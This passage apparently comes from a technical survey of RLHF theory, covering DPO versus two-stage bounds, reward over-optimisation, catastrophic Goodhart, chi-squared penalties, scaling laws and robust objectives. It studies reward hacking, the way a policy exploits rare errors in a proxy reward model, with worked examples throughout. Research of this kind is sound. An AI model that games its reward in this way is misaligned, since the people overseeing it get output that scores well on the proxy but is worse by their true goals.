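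Both figures rely on r̂ being the closest reward in the class, but maximum likelihood finds the reward that best predicts the recorded choices. Suppose the reward model is a linear function of length, and answers of 100, 110 and 200 words have true rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0. A line that falls by 0.05 every 10 words can come within 0.05 of all three, so 2ε_app is at most 0.1. But if annotators compare only the first two answers, the fitted line rises by 0.05 every 10 words and ranks the 200-word answer first. At a small β the policy gives that answer and loses 0.5. The lasting error must therefore be multiplied by a coverage factor, as in the √C · e_r term of Xu and colleagues, where the root-mean-square reward error e_r now levels off above zero.

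For DPO, Nika and colleagues replace the constant with the smaller of 2ε_app and a term of order

β · E[KL(π_θ*‖π*_β)],

where π_θ* is the log-linear policy that best approximates π*_β. They conclude that DPO can make this term vanish by letting β shrink like 1/√n, provided that the KL divergence stays bounded.

Requiring the divergence to stay bounded is a strong condition. By the KL identity, the new term is the regularised gap of π_θ*, and as β falls it approaches the true reward that this policy loses. Suppose two responses have rewards 1 and 0, π_ref splits evenly between them, and no policy in the class gives the better one more than 90% of the time. At β = 0.1 the divergence is 0.67 and the term is 0.067. At β = 0.001 the divergence is 99.7 and the term is 0.0997, close to the 0.1 that a 90% policy loses. The divergence stays bounded only if the class can still approximate π*_β as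 it concentrates on the best responses, which means that the class already contains nearly optimal policies. The counterexample of Gopalan and colleagues showed that DPO may also fail to find π_θ*.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) treat the cases separately in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. They compare the two routes on the KL-regularised objective, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation.

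| | Policy class contains π*_β | Policy class does not |
|---|---|---|
| Reward class contains r* | Equal | Two-stage at least as good |
| Reward class does not | DPO at least as good | Either can win, but equal if the classes match |

The theory therefore predicts a consistent advantage for DPO only when the policy class contains π*_β and the reward class does not contain r*. If neither class contains its target, DPO can do better or worse than the two-stage method, even when the reward class is the richer of the two. Shi and colleagues tested this with GPT-2-large, using an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. The two-stage method did better with the weak policy and an exact reward, while DPO did better with the full policy and the weak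 reward model.

A model class large enough to represent r* may still be too small to represent π*_β, because a simple reward can require a complicated policy when responses are written token by token. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters and its policy had 175 billion, but this difference in size doesn't show that the reward class is usually less able to represent its target.

### Why a low average error is not enough

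Suppose π_ref gives an ordinary answer 90% of the time, a good one 9.99% of the time and a flawed one 0.01% of the time. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1. The reward model is right about the first two but gives the flawed answer 1.5. On the reference policy's responses its root-mean-square error is 0.025, and it misranks only about 2 pairs in 10,000. The exact optimiser then produces these policies:

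| β | KL from π_ref | Chance of the flawed answer | Estimated reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.04% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.1% | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 13% | 1.06 | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 8.7 | 96% | 1.48 | −0.91 |

The estimated reward rises throughout, while the true reward peaks and then falls far below its starting point. This pattern is known as over-optimisation.

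The closed form explains why optimisation leads to the overrated answer. As 1/β increases, the average of Δ under the learned policy changes at the rate Cov_π̂(r̂, Δ). If the errors are unrelated to the true reward, this covariance is the variance of Δ, which is positive, so the policy's responses become more overrated on average even if the errors average to zero under π_ref. The average true reward changes at the rate Cov_π̂(r̂, r*), so it starts to fall once r̂ and r* are negatively correlated under the learned policy.

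### Heavy-tailed errors

The reward model in the example is bounded, and a strong enough penalty prevents the damage. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a case in which no penalty is strong enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−at) with a > 0. The paper proves that if the estimated rewards of π_ref's responses are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some policies have both an arbitrarily high estimated reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from π_ref.

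To build such a policy, take all responses that score above a high threshold t and raise their total probability to c/t. This adds roughly c or more to the average estimated reward. The KL cost is about

(c/t) · log( 1/P(r̂ > t) ).

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence goes to zero as t grows. The next table gives the KL divergence needed to add about 10 in this way.

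| Threshold t | Tail falls like t^(−3) | Tail falls like e^(−t) | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.06 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 10 | 5 million |

If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy this close to π_ref earns almost the same true reward as π_ref, so almost all of its gain in r̂ is error. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In the closed form, Z(x) is infinite for every β, so no optimal policy for r̂ exists.

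The earlier bounds exclude this by assuming bounded rewards. If r̂ has a range of B, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain in estimated reward to B√(KL/2), which is 0.022 for B = 1 and KL = 0.001. A language model with a limited context has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards are always bounded, but the bound may be too large to help. Clipping the rewards gives a smaller bound, but Kwa and colleagues warn that this can distort a goal that is itself heavy-tailed, such as trading profit, because the agent would ignore very large gains and losses.

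They also prove that the true reward grows without limit as β falls if it is unbounded and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. At any β for which the optimum exists, an independent error Δ adds KL divergence, but the learned policy still earns exactly as much true reward as π*_β. This is because exp((r* + Δ)/β) is the product of exp(r*/β) and exp(Δ/β), and reweighting by the second factor leaves the distribution of r* unchanged when Δ is independent of r*.

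Independence is a strong assumption, and it can't be replaced by the weaker condition that errors average to zero at every level of true reward. In one of the paper's examples, the true reward is standard normal, and r̂ is noisy for responses with true rewards between −1 and 1 but exact for all others. Selecting only responses with very high estimates therefore picks noisy ones. The paper gives the limiting true reward as 0. The limit should be 1, because selection still favours the best of the noisy responses, but the true reward stops growing in either case.

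To look for heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat with the Starling 7B reward model. The scores were close to normal. They also searched for high-scoring token sequences, and the best one scored 2.24 against an average of 0.33. It was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by only 0.02. This is evidence against heavy tails in that reward model, although a stronger search might find higher scores. They therefore attribute the over-optimisation seen in other experiments mainly to dependence between error and true reward.

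### A guarantee with a chi-squared penalty

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the correlation ρ between r̂ and r* on the reference policy's responses. Let σ̂ and σ* be the standard deviations of the two rewards there, and let χ² be the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² under π_ref, without the factor of one half used earlier. For any policy and any positive ρ,

(gain in true reward)/σ* ≥ (1/ρ) · [ (gain in estimated reward)/σ̂ − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) ].

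To prove this, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under π_ref, then subtract ρ times the true reward from the estimated one. The difference has mean 0 and variance 1 − ρ² under π_ref, so by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality its average under the new policy is at most √((1 − ρ²) · χ²).

Over-optimisation occurs in the three-answer example even though the correlation ρ is 0.997. The bound is still close to the actual true reward. It guarantees at least 0.88 at β = 0.2, 0.74 at β = 0.1 and −0.91 at β = 0.05, and the actual values are 0.92, 0.74 and −0.91. When β falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the KL divergence rises only from 2.0 to 2.8 but the chi-squared divergence rises from 9 to 174, because chi-squared is far more sensitive to a rare response becoming common.

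The guarantee is weak when the correlation ρ is low. No policy can raise the estimated reward by more than σ̂ · √χ². At ρ = 0.5, a policy must achieve at least 87% of that maximum increase before the bound guarantees any improvement in true reward. To use the bound, a developer also has to know ρ, which requires true rewards for a sample of π_ref's responses.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared KL and chi-squared penalties in RLHF, using a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The reference policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. With the best coefficient for each penalty, the median score over five runs was 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for chi-squared. This difference is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs (0.27), but the chi-squared runs varied less (0.07).

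### Measurements of over-optimisation

The standard experiment comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A fixed "gold" reward model labels the comparisons in place of humans, and a proxy reward model is trained on those labels. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold reward first rose like the square root of the KL divergence and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data but found no simple law for its effect.

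Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, returned to that question with newer models. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and used Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. For each of 128 new prompts, they sampled 8,192 responses and selected among them in two ways. Best-of-N takes the response with the highest proxy reward among N samples. The other method reweights the samples by exp(r̂/β), which approximates the KL-regularised optimum without reinforcement learning.

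The highest gold reward grew roughly like √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, log M explained 99.0%, and √M explained 80.3%, so the first two are hard to tell apart. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues derive the law from a model in which each response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation s. If the KL divergence is at most K, no method can gain more than

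s · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where p is the fraction of all responses that are suitable for a given prompt. The first limit comes from the KL budget. The second arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and a method knows nothing about the others. They recommend a KL budget that grows like log(pM), so ten times as much data supports an increase of about 2.3.

The square-root rise also follows from the closed form. When a policy is close to π_ref, its gain in true reward is about ρσ*√(2K), with ρ and σ* as in the chi-squared bound. If the two rewards are jointly normal, this formula is exact at every distance and the gain never peaks. The gain can therefore fall only if the relationship between r̂ and r* changes among responses that are rare under π_ref.

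The suboptimality bounds are consistent with a peak, because lowering β shrinks the penalty term but can raise the coverage factor on the reward error. In the three-answer example at β = 0.05, the Cauchy-Schwarz bound on how much r̂ overrates the policy's responses is 2.39, which equals the actual amount. We can't use any of the bounds to locate the peak unless we know which rare responses r̂ misjudges.

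Growth like √(log M) does not contradict a gap that shrinks like 1/√n, because the 1/√n rates apply to a fixed reward class with fixed coverage. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, each new comparison adds responses that the other comparisons give no information about. Their experiment does not show which kind of growth fits better, because it compared four growth formulas that never level off and did not test a ceiling minus a constant over √M.

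*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain monotonicity conditions and for sampling methods that include best-of-N, the true reward has at most one interior turning point as KL grows. Once the true reward starts to fall, it keeps falling. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) links smaller KL penalties to more reward hacking.

In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, running each configuration only once. At a learning rate of 10^(−6), every model with the bonus over-optimised, whatever the size of the bonus, while training with a KL penalty remained stable. With the bonus, the 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised even at a twentieth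 of that rate. An entropy bonus favours all possible text equally, so it does not keep the policy near responses that annotators have seen. The KL-penalised 6.9-billion-parameter model used only a small KL budget, and Çağatan and Akgün concluded from this that the suitable budget differs between models.

### More accurate reward models can produce worse policies

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly. In experiments such as those in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), higher accuracy did not necessarily produce a better policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that slow optimisation can be the reason.

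Policy-gradient methods such as PPO learn from differences in estimated reward among the responses they sample. If r̂ ranks every response correctly but gives almost the same score to all the likely ones, the gradient is close to zero. Razin and colleagues show that the time needed to raise expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least like V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of r̂ over the initial policy's responses. Training can therefore take arbitrarily long even when the reward model ranks every pair correctly. It can also be fast with a reward model that ranks nearly every pair wrongly, if that model strongly favours one good response.

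Their main experiment used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the true reward for training Pythia-2.8B. They fitted five reward models to different mixes of responses and made a sixth by compressing the differences in true reward while keeping the ranking. All six had the same overall scale.

| Reward model | Variance on the initial policy's responses | Accuracy on those responses |
|---|---|---|
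| Trained only on the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66% |
| Trained only on other models' responses | 0.314 | 59% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |

The compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one proxy raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. Across the reward models, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. With longer training, the true reward under the proxies levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

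These results do not contradict the bounds, which assume exact optimisation and so ignore training time. Razin and colleagues also found that policies trained with accurate reward models usually needed less KL divergence to reach a given true reward. But the bounds do not depend on accuracy, and even with exact optimisation, a perfectly accurate reward model can produce a suboptimal policy. If two equally likely responses are worth 1 and 0 and r̂ scores them 0.1 and 0, r̂ ranks them correctly, but at β = 0.1 the policy gives the better one only 73% of the time.

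The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so no ranking of reward models holds for every policy. Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama-3.2 models with four public reward models, and the best reward model depended on which model was being trained. The reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gains in estimated reward but not in true reward, because it was too inaccurate.

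### Robust objectives

A developer who knows roughly how wrong r̂ may be can choose a policy that hedges against every reward within that distance. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) compares two ways to do this. For each prompt, both methods use the set of rewards whose differences from r̂ total at most δ over all responses. One maximises the lowest expected reward over this set, and the other minimises the largest regret, meaning the loss relative to the best policy for the same reward.

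The regret has a simple form. For a policy that gives response i with probability π_i, the largest regret on a prompt is

δ + max_i( r̂_i − δπ_i ) − Σ_i π_i r̂_i.

Suppose the estimated rewards of two responses are 1 and 0, and δ = 2.

| Chance of the response that r̂ prefers | Lowest expected reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 75% | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| 100% | −1 | 1 |

An even split maximises the worst-case value but ignores the ranking completely, whereas giving the preferred response 75% of the time minimises the worst-case regret. As δ grows, the regret-minimising policy also approaches an even split. When δ is below 1, no reward in the set reverses the ranking, so both methods always give the preferred response. Regret also suits comparison data better because adding f(x) to a candidate reward leaves its regret unchanged.

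Wang and colleagues turn this into a bonus for responses with a high estimated reward and a low probability under the policy. They add it to GRPO, a variant of PPO that scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt. The peak gold reward on held-out prompts was 1.43, compared with 1.27 for ordinary GRPO, 1.20 for PPO and 0.79 for the worst-case-value method. A developer would need access to the gold reward to stop training at that peak. The guarantee on regret also covers only rewards within δ of r̂, and a developer cannot determine the right δ from the comparisons if the reward class is wrong.

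### When preferences are not Bradley-Terry

A flexible reward class does not help if no reward function explains the annotators' choices. The mildest departure from the Bradley-Terry model is random labelling, where annotators pick at random in a fraction γ of comparisons and otherwise follow the model. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) claims that DPO then has a bias of order γ, while a two-stage method with a large enough reward model reduces it to order γ².

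The difference may come from the choice of gap. It cannot come from the fit, because both methods minimise the same loss and learn the same reward when their classes match. For γ = 0.08, β = 1 and two equally likely responses whose rewards differ by 1, both methods learn a reward difference of 0.91. The resulting policy's expected true reward is 0.018 below that of π*_β, which is first order in γ, while the regularised gap is 0.0009, which is second order.

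Disagreement between people does more damage. Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as subjective and varying between annotators, and Wang and colleagues define the true reward as an average over users. Suppose A's reward is 1 higher than B's for 70% of people and 4 lower for the other 30%, and each person follows the Bradley-Terry model. B's average reward is 0.5 higher, but A wins 51.7% of comparisons, so even with unlimited data the fitted reward puts A ahead by 0.07. At β = 0.01, with a π_ref that gives A and B equal probability, the policy gives A 99.9% of the time and loses almost 0.5 in average reward compared with always giving B.

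This affects each guarantee differently:

- The PPO-style bound of Xu and colleagues still holds with the average reward as r*, because its proof never uses the Bradley-Terry model. But e_r no longer goes to zero as annotators label more pairs.
- DPO's bound loses its first step, which needs a policy whose implied reward generates the labels. In the example DPO gives A as often as the two-stage method does.
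- Pessimistic methods can become overconfident. Their width Γ accounts for label noise and shrinks like 1/√n, while the error of 0.57 in the reward difference stays, so with enough data the interval excludes the true difference.
- The doubly robust bound on the win rate survives, as its regret theorem does not assume Bradley-Terry, but the conversion to true reward fails. Always giving A has the highest win rate and the lower average reward.

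With cyclic preferences, no r* exists, and the fitted reward depends on which pairs annotators saw. In the earlier cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time. If all three pairs are equally common, the fitted rewards are equal, and both PPO-style methods and DPO return π_ref. If nearly every comparison involves C, B's fitted reward is about 2.8 higher than A's, although A beats B 80% of the time. Collecting fresh comparisons from the current policy changes the mix of pairs, so the fitted ranking can change from one round to the next.
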